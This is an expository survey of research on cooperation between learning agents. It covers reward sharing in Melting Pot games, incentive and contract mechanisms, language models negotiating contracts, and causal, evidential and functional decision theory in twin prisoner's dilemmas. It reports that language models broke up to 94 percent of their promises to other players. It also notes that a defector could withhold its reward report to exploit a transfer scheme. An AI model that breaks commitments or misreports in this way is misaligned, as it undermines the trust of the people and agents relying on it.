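Policies can also be partly cooperative. The researchers illustrate this with a public goods game in which contributions up to some amount have a higher multiplier than contributions beyond it. Suppose four players have one unit each, and the multiplier is 2.4 for the first half of a player's unit and 1.6 for the second half. Dividing each multiplier by the number of players gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. Players who keep between 0.4 and 0.6 of their rewards contribute half a unit, and those who keep less than 0.4 contribute everything. The self-interest level refers to full cooperation, so sharing too little to reach it may still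 increase contributions.

### Estimating the level from trained agents

Nobody can list every policy in a large Markov game and compare their rewards. The researchers instead train agents without sharing, then find out how much sharing it takes to change what they do. They use three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of agents:

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back faster when more are left in the same patch, and never grow back in an empty patch.
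- In Clean Up, seven agents also collect apples worth 1 each, but apples grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms. A red one gives 1 to the eater, a green one gives 2 split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 split among everyone except the eater. Orange ones destroy red ones. Eating any kind makes more of that kind grow.

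The researchers begin training with one agent and gradually add the others. During this phase, each agent keeps all of its reward, which encourages selfish habits. The researchers then introduce reward exchange and, over nine stages of 18 million training steps each, lower the share of its reward that each agent keeps. They repeat the process five times from different starting points.

To estimate the level, they find the kept share with the highest average total reward, then the largest share whose total is not statistically worse. If agents that start selfish become cooperative at this share, cooperation probably doesn't depend on a lucky start. The table gives the average totals near the estimated levels.

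| Kept share | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| **0.46** | 208 | – |
| **0.33** | 295 | 3,646 |
| **0.29** | 540 | 4,173 |
| **0.25** | 510 | 4,613 |
| **0.22** | 524 | 4,289 |
| **0.18** | – | 4,313 |

The researchers place the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. If seven agents shared equally, each would keep 0.14. An agent that keeps 0.29 values its own apple two and a half times as much as another agent's apple, and an agent that keeps 0.25 values its own twice as much.

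In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing without any sharing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. An agent that takes an apple gets all of its value, while the loss from slower growth falls on the whole group. With more agents, each bears less of this loss.

In a recording of one Clean Up group before sharing, three agents clean until apples appear, then leave to collect them. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleans full-time and collects no apples. At a kept share of 0.25, a full-time cleaner would receive an eighth of every apple's value. If the other six agents collected equal parts of the total of 4,613, the cleaner would end up with about 577 and each of the others with about 673.

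The estimates are rough because they come from five runs and a few values of the share of reward that agents keep. The Clean Up estimate also depends on the threshold for statistical significance. The total at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, and the researchers count a total as worse if its p-value is below 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the same method would have put the level between 0.29 and 0.33, as in Commons Harvest.

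A further experiment started with agents that had learned each game with no other agents present. They learned to cooperate when they kept the estimated share of their own rewards, and more slowly when they kept slightly more than the estimated range. Without sharing, they did not learn to cooperate. Similarly, in Stag Hunt, agents that do not expect selfish play can still cooperate when they share too little to make cooperation dominant. The researchers recommend that agents keep the lower share because it also works for agents that start out selfish.

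### Failures of incentive and failures of learning

In Externality Mushrooms, total reward fell slightly as the agents shared more of their rewards. To find out why, the researchers mixed agents with cooperative and defecting policies in different proportions and measured what each kind earned. Total reward was highest with one defector, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma. An agent generally earned more by cooperating, because the green mushrooms it ate led to more green mushrooms, which the others then ate and shared.

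Yet agents trained in the full group from the beginning ate almost only red mushrooms. In a group of five, a green mushroom immediately gives its eater 0.4, while a red one gives 1. A further benefit comes many steps later, when other agents eat the new green mushrooms, but the agents did not learn to connect it with what they had eaten. Agents that began alone learned to eat green mushrooms, because a lone agent gets the full 2 from each one.

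These agents failed to learn what was already in their interest. In Commons Harvest, the same kind of test shows a real conflict of interest. A defecting policy earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many of the other agents cooperated, but each additional cooperator raised the agents' total reward.

Learning also fails in Commons Harvest, even after sharing removes the conflict between the agents. At a kept share of 0.14, all seven agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at the others' expense. But the group still collects less than one agent trained alone. All seven would be better off if one followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner, but they did not learn to do this.

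This limits what *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* can measure. If the agents fail to learn to cooperate at a kept share where cooperating would earn them more reward, the estimate is too low. It could also be too high if the learning method never found an especially rewarding way to exploit the others. The figures therefore describe these games as played by agents that use one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. They also cover only reward exchange, and the researchers leave contracts that target particular players for later work.

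### Gifts, incentives, shares and contracts

Under reward exchange, someone decides before training what share of its own reward each agent keeps. Other methods leave more of the decision to the agents. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) adds an action that lets an agent give reward to another agent. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) lets agents trade shares in their rewards, and reports that this improved cooperation during certain phases of training.

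An independent learner has little reason to keep giving away reward. Suppose an agent in the running example gives the other an amount *g* whenever the other cooperates, which happens with probability *p*. This lowers the giver's reward by *gp* on average. If the giver treats *p* as fixed, it can raise its own reward by lowering *g*. Giving may raise *p* later, but an independent learner doesn't take this into account because it treats the other agent as part of its surroundings.

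In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), by Yang and colleagues, each agent learns a separate function that sets how much it rewards the others for their actions. To improve this function, the giver calculates how an incentive will change the recipient's next learning step, and how the recipient's new behaviour will affect the giver's own reward. In the running example, an incentive of 1.5 for cooperating turns the other agent's loss of 1 into a gain of 0.5. If the other agent switches from never cooperating to always cooperating, the giver gains 3, or 1.5 after subtracting the incentive.

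Kölle and colleagues compared methods in a small version of Clean Up with two agents, one placed by the river and the other near the apples. Without incentives, the reward stayed very low. With learned incentives, the agent by the river cleaned it and the other collected apples.

One method lets agents trade shares in each other's rewards, as investors trade shares in companies. The test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. The best possible total is therefore −2 per round, when both cooperate.

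| Arrangement | Total reward the agents reach |
|---|---|
| **No sharing** | −4 |
| **Rewards always split equally** | −2 |
| **Each agent chooses in each round whether to share** | −4 |
| **Agents trade half of their rewards** | −2 |

When sharing was optional, the agents split their rewards equally only if both chose to share in that round. They learned to defect. Defecting without sharing is not quite dominant here, although Kölle and colleagues say it is. Against an agent that defects and offers to share, it gives −2, while cooperating and offering to share gives −1.5. But an agent has no good reason to defect and offer to share, because defecting without sharing is never worse and is better against a cooperator who offers to share. If one rules out that choice for both agents, defecting without sharing is dominant.

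The difficulty arises because each agent chooses whether to share and whether to cooperate at the same time, so neither can make its cooperation depend on an agreement already in force. Traded shares, by contrast, carry over to later rounds. Two defectors each get −2 whether or not they swap half of their rewards, but the swap makes cooperating better for both. Neither can reverse the swap alone, because every trade needs both agents' consent.

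The agents took a long time to learn this, and they first drifted towards mutual defection. When they could trade in steps of 10 percent, cooperation seemed stable once each held about 40 percent of its own reward. Given the rewards, cooperating is better whenever an agent holds less than 2/3 of its own reward, so 60 percent would have been low enough. But the advantage of cooperating is only 0.2 at 60 percent, compared with 0.8 at 40 percent. Perhaps the agents needed the larger advantage to learn reliably, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

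*D3C* (Gemp et al., 2022) adapts the mix of rewards to lower the price of anarchy. It aims to improve local Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by making a small change to its policy. In the running example, an agent that adjusted its kept share by watching only the final outcome would have trouble. The total is 2 for every kept share above 3/4 and 6 below it, so a small change that leaves the share above 3/4 has no visible effect.

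*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) instead lets agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. The agents negotiate a number in a fixed type of contract, which is easier to learn than writing the contract themselves. The contract could, for instance, require anyone who defects to pay the other agent that amount. In the running example, any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. A payment of 1.2 has the same effect as keeping 0.7 of one's reward, because in both cases a lone defector ends up with 2.8 and a lone cooperator with 1.2.

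According to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some contracts of this kind rule out equilibria with less than the highest total payoff, but divide the gains unequally. One would expect the same from CDT agents when one can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### When the size of rewards changes

An incentive that is large enough now may be too small after the rewards change. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study agents whose rewards grow or shrink during training, for instance because demand changes or a sensor wears out. The ranking of the rewards stays the same, so the social dilemma remains.

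One earlier method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. When both cooperate, each agent's reward rises by two tokens. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gains one token and the defector loses one. With tokens worth 1, two cooperators in the running example get 5 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3. If all the game's rewards are multiplied by ten, two cooperators get 32 each but a lone defector gets 39, so the tokens are too small to prevent defection. Learned incentives have a similar weakness when rewards change, because the agents have learned amounts that suit the old rewards and need time to adjust.

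The new method, called DRIVE, bases each transfer on the difference between the agents' rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the result. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts its reply from its own reward.

Suppose an agent in the running example keeps defecting against a cooperator. It reports 4, the cooperator's average is 0, and the reply is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. If both cooperate or both defect, the replies are zero and the rewards don't change. With these exchanges, cooperating is better than defecting by 3 whatever the other agent does.

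For two agents, DRIVE has the same effect as a contract to swap rewards completely (a kept share of 0). It still works if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, but so does any contract with a fixed kept share below the threshold. The proof that DRIVE handles such changes is therefore no reason to prefer it to ordinary reward exchange. Its advantage is that nobody has to know the threshold in advance.

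The penalty is also smaller for an occasional defector. If the cooperator has been getting 3 until now, its average is still close to 3, so it replies with about −1. The defector ends up with about 3, the same as it would have gotten by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues used the average so that agents would respond to repeated exploitation and not to one lucky result.

They tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game, and a harvesting game with 12 agents. They ran each method 20 times, with 4,000 training rounds per run. Rewards rose steadily to five times their original size under one schedule, fell to about 2 percent of it under another, rose in steps under a third, and rose and fell under a fourth, sometimes almost to zero.

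With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. With changing rewards, MATE got worse in every case except the harvesting game with steadily rising rewards, and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives at all. Learned incentives remained effective in the four-agent coin game but not elsewhere. The first three schedules hardly affected DRIVE. Cooperation dipped under the fourth when the rewards came close to zero, then recovered. The researchers rescaled the agents' results after each training round so that plain learners were unaffected by the changes. The differences between the methods therefore come mostly from the incentives, not from trouble learning from very large or very small numbers.

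All these schedules change every agent's rewards in the same way. DRIVE would be much less suitable if only one agent's rewards grew, because it would treat the difference as a sign of exploitation. If the row player's rewards in the running example are doubled, mutual cooperation gives the row player 6 and the column player 3. If both report their rewards, DRIVE changes these to 0 and 9.

DRIVE also relies on agents to report honestly. In their analysis of a two-player game, Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a defector that sends no report keeps its full reward of 4. They argue that this agent gains no stable advantage because it misses the benefits of the exchange, but two cooperators exchange replies of zero, so in this game it misses nothing. A CDT agent that could choose whether to report would defect and send no report. DRIVE is therefore better suited to agents whose developer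 controls their training than to agents with different owners.

### Language models that write their own contracts

Language models can read the rules of a game and propose terms in words, so researchers don't have to train a new agent for each type of contract. Tewolde and colleagues had six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, play four games against each other: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who then decides whether to share the returns. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points.

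In the contract condition, each model first proposed a contract that set payments between the players based on their acts. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. The payments moved points between players without adding any.

The table gives the models' average results on a scale where 0 is what they would get if everyone defected and 1 if everyone cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

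| | All models equally common | After the successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without contracts or repetition, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. This may not be true of language models in general. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people, who cooperate 20 to 50 percent of the time across studies of the prisoner's dilemma. Every model either cooperated far more often than people do or didn't cooperate at all.

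Without contracts, selfish behaviour becomes more common as successful models spread. A contract that penalises defection gives cooperative models the advantage, so cooperation spreads instead. Most of the reasons the models gave referred to their own payoffs, which fits this explanation, although stated reasons are only weak evidence of what led to a choice.

Some of the remaining failures came from the contracts. About 94 percent of proposals in the public goods game, and 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, made cooperation weakly dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposals from the smallest model, Qwen3-30B, made mutual cooperation an equilibrium but did not make cooperation weakly dominant. In the trust game, every model but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a suitable contract only 50 to 67 percent of the time.

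Other failures happened even though the incentives were right. GPT-4o sometimes identified the dominant act and then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also failed to cooperate reliably in the contract condition of Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without payments. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

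The models also differed in how much they gained. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.138 with contracts, more than it would have gotten if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous in this condition.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied bargaining over a longer game. Two copies of the same model move across a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

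The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they can break these promises. The six models broke 32 percent of them on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B. When software enforced a contract that listed who would pay for which squares, the average total rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

On half of the 80 boards, the red player can reach the goal alone, and the blue player needs its help. Contracts over squares raised the blue player's average reward by 68 percent on these boards and did not significantly change the red player's. A transfer of points could have given the red player a reason to help. Suppose both players take the shortest route and the blue player needs only one red chip. The red player loses 5 points by giving up the chip, and the blue player's result rises from 0 to 75. Any transfer of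 between 5 and 75 points to the red player would leave both better off.

Wyse and colleagues tested a contract of this kind, in which each player could promise the other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. The models usually reached an agreement, but the terms were often lopsided. On 39 percent of the boards where only the blue player needed help, the contract promised points to just one player. The red player did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, gaining 7.4 points on average.

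The form of the contract also affected what the models did afterwards. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal 61 percent of the time without a contract and 79 percent with an enforced list of squares. When another model had to interpret an agreement in ordinary language, the figure fell to 46 percent. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players usually still had to trade for the rest. With ordinary-language agreements they proposed about half as many further trades, and when they refused one, they nearly always said that the agreement already covered what they needed. A player that failed to get the last chip it needed lost the 20 points for finishing and the value of its remaining chips, so the players had a strong incentive to keep trading, but they misjudged what their contract had secured.

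## A player who faces its own copy

A player that can't sign a contract or collect a payment may still know something useful about the other player. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player faces a copy of itself. Neither can affect what the other does, but they reason the same way from the same information, so each expects the other's choice to match its own. With the running example's rewards, both will get 3 or both will get 1.

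Philosophers usually tell this story about psychological twins, whom few people will ever meet. But people copy software all the time, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that several people might each use a copy of the same program to act for them.

### Lewis's argument

The twin prisoner's dilemma resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the predictor did. But agents who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million, while those who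 take both usually leave with $1,000.

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces this same problem. In his version, each of two prisoners can take $1,000 or leave it, and leaving it gives the other prisoner $1 million. The game has the same form as the running example, with a cost of 1,000 and a benefit of 1,000,000 instead of 1 and 3.

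In both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can take a thousand, and nothing it does now affects whether it also gets a million. The only difference is that the million depends on a prediction in the first and on the other prisoner's choice in the second. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. No one has to make a prediction either, as long as the million depends on some process that could have predicted the choice. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in that situation, such as the other prisoner.

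Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts that causal and evidential reasoning conflict in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, but doubts that the two problems are quite the same. Newcomb's predictor predicts what one particular person will do, while a fellow prisoner is an equally good replica of anyone else of the same type. Neal therefore compares the prisoner's dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the opaque box contains the million if most people in some population take one box. This point applies to ordinary people who resemble each other somewhat, but it applies less to an exact copy, which resembles this player more closely than it resembles anyone else.

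### The case for defecting

Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the players are, and however certain they are of choosing alike, because defecting is still worth 1 more whatever the copy does. Suppose two copies have just cooperated and have 3 each. On this view, either would have had 4 if it had defected, because the other would still have cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness. Cooperating is auspicious because it indicates that the copy has probably cooperated too, but it does not cause the copy to cooperate.

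Critics reply that copies who cooperate get 3 each, while copies who follow CDT get 1 each. They ask why defectors aren't rich if defecting is so rational. Neal answers that cooperators don't do better when people from a single population meet at random, because a cooperator is no more likely than a defector to meet a cooperator. For cooperators to do better, there have to be several groups, some more cooperative than others, and people have to meet only members of their own group. The table applies his reasoning to the running example, with two groups of equal size.

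| | Group where 90% cooperate | Group where 10% cooperate | Average over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 |
| **Defectors** | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.54 |

Cooperators do better on average because nine-tenths of them belong to the cooperative group. But within each group, defectors get 1 more than cooperators, and nobody can change groups by cooperating. Neal suspects that people who still feel uneasy about defecting morally object to the assumption that the players are completely selfish.

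This is a good answer when players resemble each other because of their background. It is less satisfying for exact copies, because both copies cooperate or both defect, so neither ever gets 4 or 0. The case for defecting depends entirely on what a player would have gotten if it had acted differently and its copy had still acted the same way.

If a CDT agent could turn itself into a cooperator before it was copied, it would do so, because this would cause both copies to cooperate. A defender of CDT can still call the later act of cooperating irrational, as with Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

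Neal defends taking both boxes, except when the predictor works by simulating a person's thoughts in detail. A CDT agent then can't tell whether it is the person or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the real person to receive a million. The agent therefore takes one box, provided that it would care about the real person's money even if it were the simulation. This exception doesn't carry over to the twin prisoner's dilemma when the players are selfish, because a copy that doesn't know which player it is still knows that defecting adds 1 to its own reward.

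### The evidential case for cooperating

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) uses nearly the same formula as a CDT agent:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*K* | *A*) × U(*A*, *K*)

The difference is that P(*K* | *A*) is the probability of *K* given that the agent does *A*, so it can vary from one act to another. Here, *K* is what the other player does. Let *a* be the chance that the other player acts alike, whichever act the agent chooses. Then:

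V(cooperate) = 3*a* + 0(1 − *a*) = 3*a*

V(defect) = 1*a* + 4(1 − *a*) = 4 − 3*a*

Cooperating is better if *a* is above 2/3. With an exact copy, *a* is 1, so the agent compares a reward of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. With the rewards that Lewis used, *a* only has to be above 0.5005, so cooperating is better even with a poor replica.

One argument for EDT is that a CDT agent facing an exact copy agrees that it will get 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. It still defects, because it compares these payoffs with outcomes that it is sure won't happen. Leslie (1991) goes further. He imagines a double in another half of the universe who is bound to do whatever Leslie does, and says that he "quasi-causes" the double's acts. He thinks quasi-causation is just as good as real causation for making sure that things get done.

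The usual objection is that the same reasoning leads to bad choices in other cases. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A person who likes smoking would then seem to have good reason to smoke. An evidential agent refrains because smoking is a sign of the lesion, even though refraining does nothing for its health. Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent already knows how much it wants to smoke, so smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion.

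That reply could also undermine cooperation with a copy. If a player already knows which way it is inclined, its act might tell it nothing new about the other player. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, answers that two players may share a way of deliberating and not just an inclination. Neither knows how the deliberation will end until it has decided, so the decision is still evidence of what the other will do. This answer seems right for copies, but it doesn't help in every case.

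Neal describes a voter who is tolerant and conscientious and supports the liberal candidate. Most conscientious people support the conservative, and the voter takes their own decision to vote as a sign that other conscientious people will vote. Voting would then be bad news for the liberal, so an evidential agent stays at home, even if voting takes almost no effort.

### The functional case for cooperating

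Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, try to develop a theory that recommends both cooperating with copies and smoking in the lesion case. An agent following their theory regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. A copy computes the same function, so when the agent imagines cooperating, it imagines that both cooperate and each get 3. When it imagines defecting, it imagines that both defect and each get 1, so it chooses to cooperate.

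They compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. A lesion, by contrast, doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision. So the agent assumes the same chance of cancer whether it imagines smoking or not, and it smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that a CDT agent should accept. Before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent would gladly bind itself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because this wouldn't prevent cancer. The two problems therefore differ even by causal standards.

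MacDermott and colleagues say that CDT agents and functional agents disagree because they imagine changing a program in different ways. A CDT agent imagines a physical change to what the program does on a single machine, which leaves the copy as it was. A functional agent imagines a logical change, in which the source code produces different behaviour wherever it runs, so the copy's behaviour changes too.

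A fixed program in a fixed situation has only one possible output. To consider a different output, a functional agent has to imagine that a mathematical fact is false and work out what else would then be different. The answer seems clear for an exact copy, but it may not be for a program that is merely similar. A CDT agent facing an exact copy also has to imagine something odd, namely that two identical programs with identical inputs do different things. Neither side can show that the other has miscalculated, because they disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice.

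### How similar the players have to be

The evidential condition has a simpler form if one defines the correlation *r* between the players' choices as:

*r* = P(the other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(the other cooperates | I defect)

If cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by *r*, it raises the expected benefit by *rb*. It also reduces the player's own reward by *c*, so an evidential agent cooperates if *rb* > *c*. When *a* is the same for both acts, *r* is 2*a* − 1, so the threshold of 2/3 for *a* in the running example corresponds to a threshold of 1/3 for *r*.

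A player doesn't need to be sure that it faces a copy. If it gives probability *u* to facing an exact copy, and otherwise thinks the other's choice has nothing to do with its own, *r* equals *u*. In the running example, the threshold for cooperating is then a one-in-three chance of facing a copy. The player might also be unsure which decision rule is correct. Suppose it gives probability *e* to the evidential view, and weights each view's expected gain by that view's probability. It then cooperates if *eub* > *c*. If *e* and *u* are both 1/2, *eu* is 1/4, which is too low for it to cooperate in the running example.

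Two players can share a decision rule and still choose differently. Two evidential agents, for example, can have different beliefs about how similar they are, and one that puts *r* below 1/3 will defect. If they hold the same beliefs but arrived at them by unrelated routes, their cooperation would be a coincidence, because one could have concluded something else without any change in the other. Likewise, an evidential agent that meets a program that always cooperates may mistake it for a copy. It then cooperates and gets 3, when it would have gotten 4 by defecting.

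Two copies of a CDT agent always make the same choice, which is to defect. Their choices are as strongly linked as those of any other copies, but each agent ignores the link when it decides.

The correlation may be small between people who have little in common. Neal considers a player who sees itself as a typical member of a population and treats its own choice as one more observation of how such people behave. If its prior knowledge is equivalent to having watched *n* people, half of whom cooperated, *r* is 1/(*n* + 1). With a cost of 1,000 and a benefit of 1,000,000, an evidential agent cooperates as long as *n* is below about 1,000. In the running example, it is already indifferent when *n* is 2. Evidential cooperation between strangers is therefore plausible only when the benefit is very large compared with the cost or when the players know very little about how people behave.

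### The same threshold as concern for the other player

A CDT agent that gives the other player's reward a weight of *w* cooperates if *wb* > *c*, so its threshold in the running example is also 1/3. The conditions have the same form because in each case the agent gives up *c* and counts only a fraction of *b*. The CDT agent causes the other player to receive *b* and values this at *wb*, whereas an agent that relies on correlation treats its own cooperation as evidence that it will receive *b*, which raises its expected reward by *rb*.

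Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who used it to explain why animals help their relatives. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) describes a population of two types that meet in pairs. Altruists lose *c* and give their partner *b*, and selfish types do nothing. If altruists are more likely than selfish types to meet altruists, the altruistic type spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the difference between two probabilities defined above. Okasha and Martens then ask what a rational player would have to want to choose the type that evolution favours. In this game, it could want to maximize its own payoff plus *r* times its partner's.

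*Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms 2002) derives Hamilton's rule from the evidential formula. A type's average success depends on which partners it meets, so a biologist has to use probabilities conditional on the type. The animals don't need to reason evidentially for this to work. The calculation predicts which type will spread, but it doesn't settle what a single player should do once it has a partner.

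*Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* argues that two mathematically equivalent models of altruism need not describe the same causal process. The same applies to *w* and *r*. A player with a weight of 1/2 cooperates with a stranger, and even with someone it knows will defect. A selfish evidential agent defects in both cases, because its act is then no evidence of what the other will do. Reward sharing also works between strangers, but someone has to enforce the contract. Correlation needs no contract, but it works only between players who are similar enough and know it.

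The thresholds can also differ when the cost or benefit depends on what the other player does. In the earlier variant of the running example where mutual defection gives each player 1.5, a CDT agent needs a weight above 1/3 to cooperate with a cooperator and above 3/5 to cooperate with a defector. An evidential agent has a single threshold. If the other player is as likely to match cooperation as defection, it cooperates when *r* is above 5/11, or about 0.45.

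The difference is larger in an example from Skyrms. The table shows the rewards, and the utilities of players who care about each other's rewards as much as their own.

| | Rewards | Utilities, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 1, 7 | 8, 8 |
| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 7, 1 | 8, 8 |
| **Both defect** | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

Two evidential copies both cooperate, since 3 is more than 2. But if two CDT agents both have a weight of 1, each wants to do the opposite of what the other does, as in the earlier games that needed a lone defector. If each is confident that the other will cooperate, both defect.

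Another utility function avoids this problem. Okasha and Martens describe a measure, proposed by Alan Grafen in 1979, that gives a weight of *r* to what the player would get if its partner did the same as it does, and 1 − *r* to what it actually gets. In Skyrms's example, with *r* equal to 1, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2. If the partner copies the player's act with probability *r* and otherwise chooses independently, one can calculate that a CDT agent with this utility makes the same choice as a selfish evidential agent in every symmetric two-player game. This utility is an odd thing to want, though, because part of it comes from an outcome that may not happen.

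### Sharing rewards with a similar player

Two evidential agents can also sign a sharing contract. If a player cooperates, its own reward before sharing changes by *rb* − *c* on average. The other player's reward rises by *b*, but the other is also more likely to cooperate, which costs it *rc*. If each player keeps a share *s*, cooperating is therefore better if:

*s*(*rb* − *c*) + (1 − *s*)(*b* − *rc*) > 0

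With no correlation, this gives the CDT threshold, *s* < *b*/(*b* + *c*). With no sharing, it gives *rb* > *c*. With an exact copy, both brackets equal *b* − *c*, so the players cooperate whatever share they keep. Between these cases, the more correlated the players are, the less they need to share, and vice versa. The table gives the thresholds for the running example.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that the other acts alike | Players cooperate if they keep less than |
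|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **0.1** | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| **0.2** | 0.6 | 0.875 |
| **0.3** | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| **above 1/3** | above 2/3 | any share works |

The condition is easier to interpret if one converts the kept share into a weight on the other's reward, *w* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. It then becomes:

(*r* + *w*)/(1 + *rw*) > *c*/*b*

Correlation and concern have exactly the same effect in this formula. Their combined effect is slightly less than their sum, because a player with a stake in the other's reward also shares the other's loss from cooperating. If *r* and *w* are both 0.2, neither alone reaches the threshold of 1/3, but their combined value is about 0.38, which does. Neal makes the related point that evidential agents who care a little about each other need even less correlation to cooperate.

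The calculation assumes that the contract doesn't change the correlation, which may not be true. Suppose two players with an *r* of 0.2 agree to keep a share of 0.85 each. If each becomes certain that the other will cooperate, its own act is no longer evidence of what the other will do, so *r* falls to 0 and it wants to defect again. A kept share below 3/4 avoids this problem, because cooperating is better even without correlation.

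### What cooperation reveals about the players

An observer who sees two agents cooperate may be looking at CDT agents that keep 0.7 of their rewards, or at selfish evidential agents that share nothing and think the other has a 70 percent chance of acting the same way. In both cases, cooperating is better than defecting by 0.2. The table shows what different agents do in four versions of the running example. It assumes that the people with a similar background have a correlation of 0.64, as in the two groups above, and that this correlation comes from their upbringing, not from shared reasoning.

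| | Exact copy | Similar background | Unrelated stranger | Stranger, with each keeping 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish CDT agent** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| **CDT agent with *w* = 1/2** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Selfish evidential agent** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Selfish functional agent** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

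An observer can tell a selfish CDT agent from the rest by watching it play against a copy of itself. To tell whether any of the rest follows an unusual decision rule or cares about the other player, the observer also needs to know what it does against a stranger.

Before an agent chooses, the observer could also tell it what the other player has done. An evidential agent then learns nothing more about the other player from its own act, so it defects, while an agent that cares enough about the other player still cooperates. A functional agent is harder to predict. MacDermott and colleagues show that in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent takes both, but a functional agent takes only one, because it chooses the policy it would have wanted the predictor to foresee.

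A selfish CDT agent will stop cooperating if its contract is cancelled, but so will an evidential agent with an *r* of 0.2, because its correlation with the other player is too low to sustain cooperation without the contract. An observer who wants to rule out evidential reasoning by cancelling the contract therefore has to test players who know that they are very much alike.

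## Training a language model against copies of itself

The August 2026 paper *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports what happened when researchers used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, to play against copies of itself.

The researchers wrote 32 prompts. Each described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of it reading the same prompt, and used one of two sets of points.

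| | 16 prompts | The other 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
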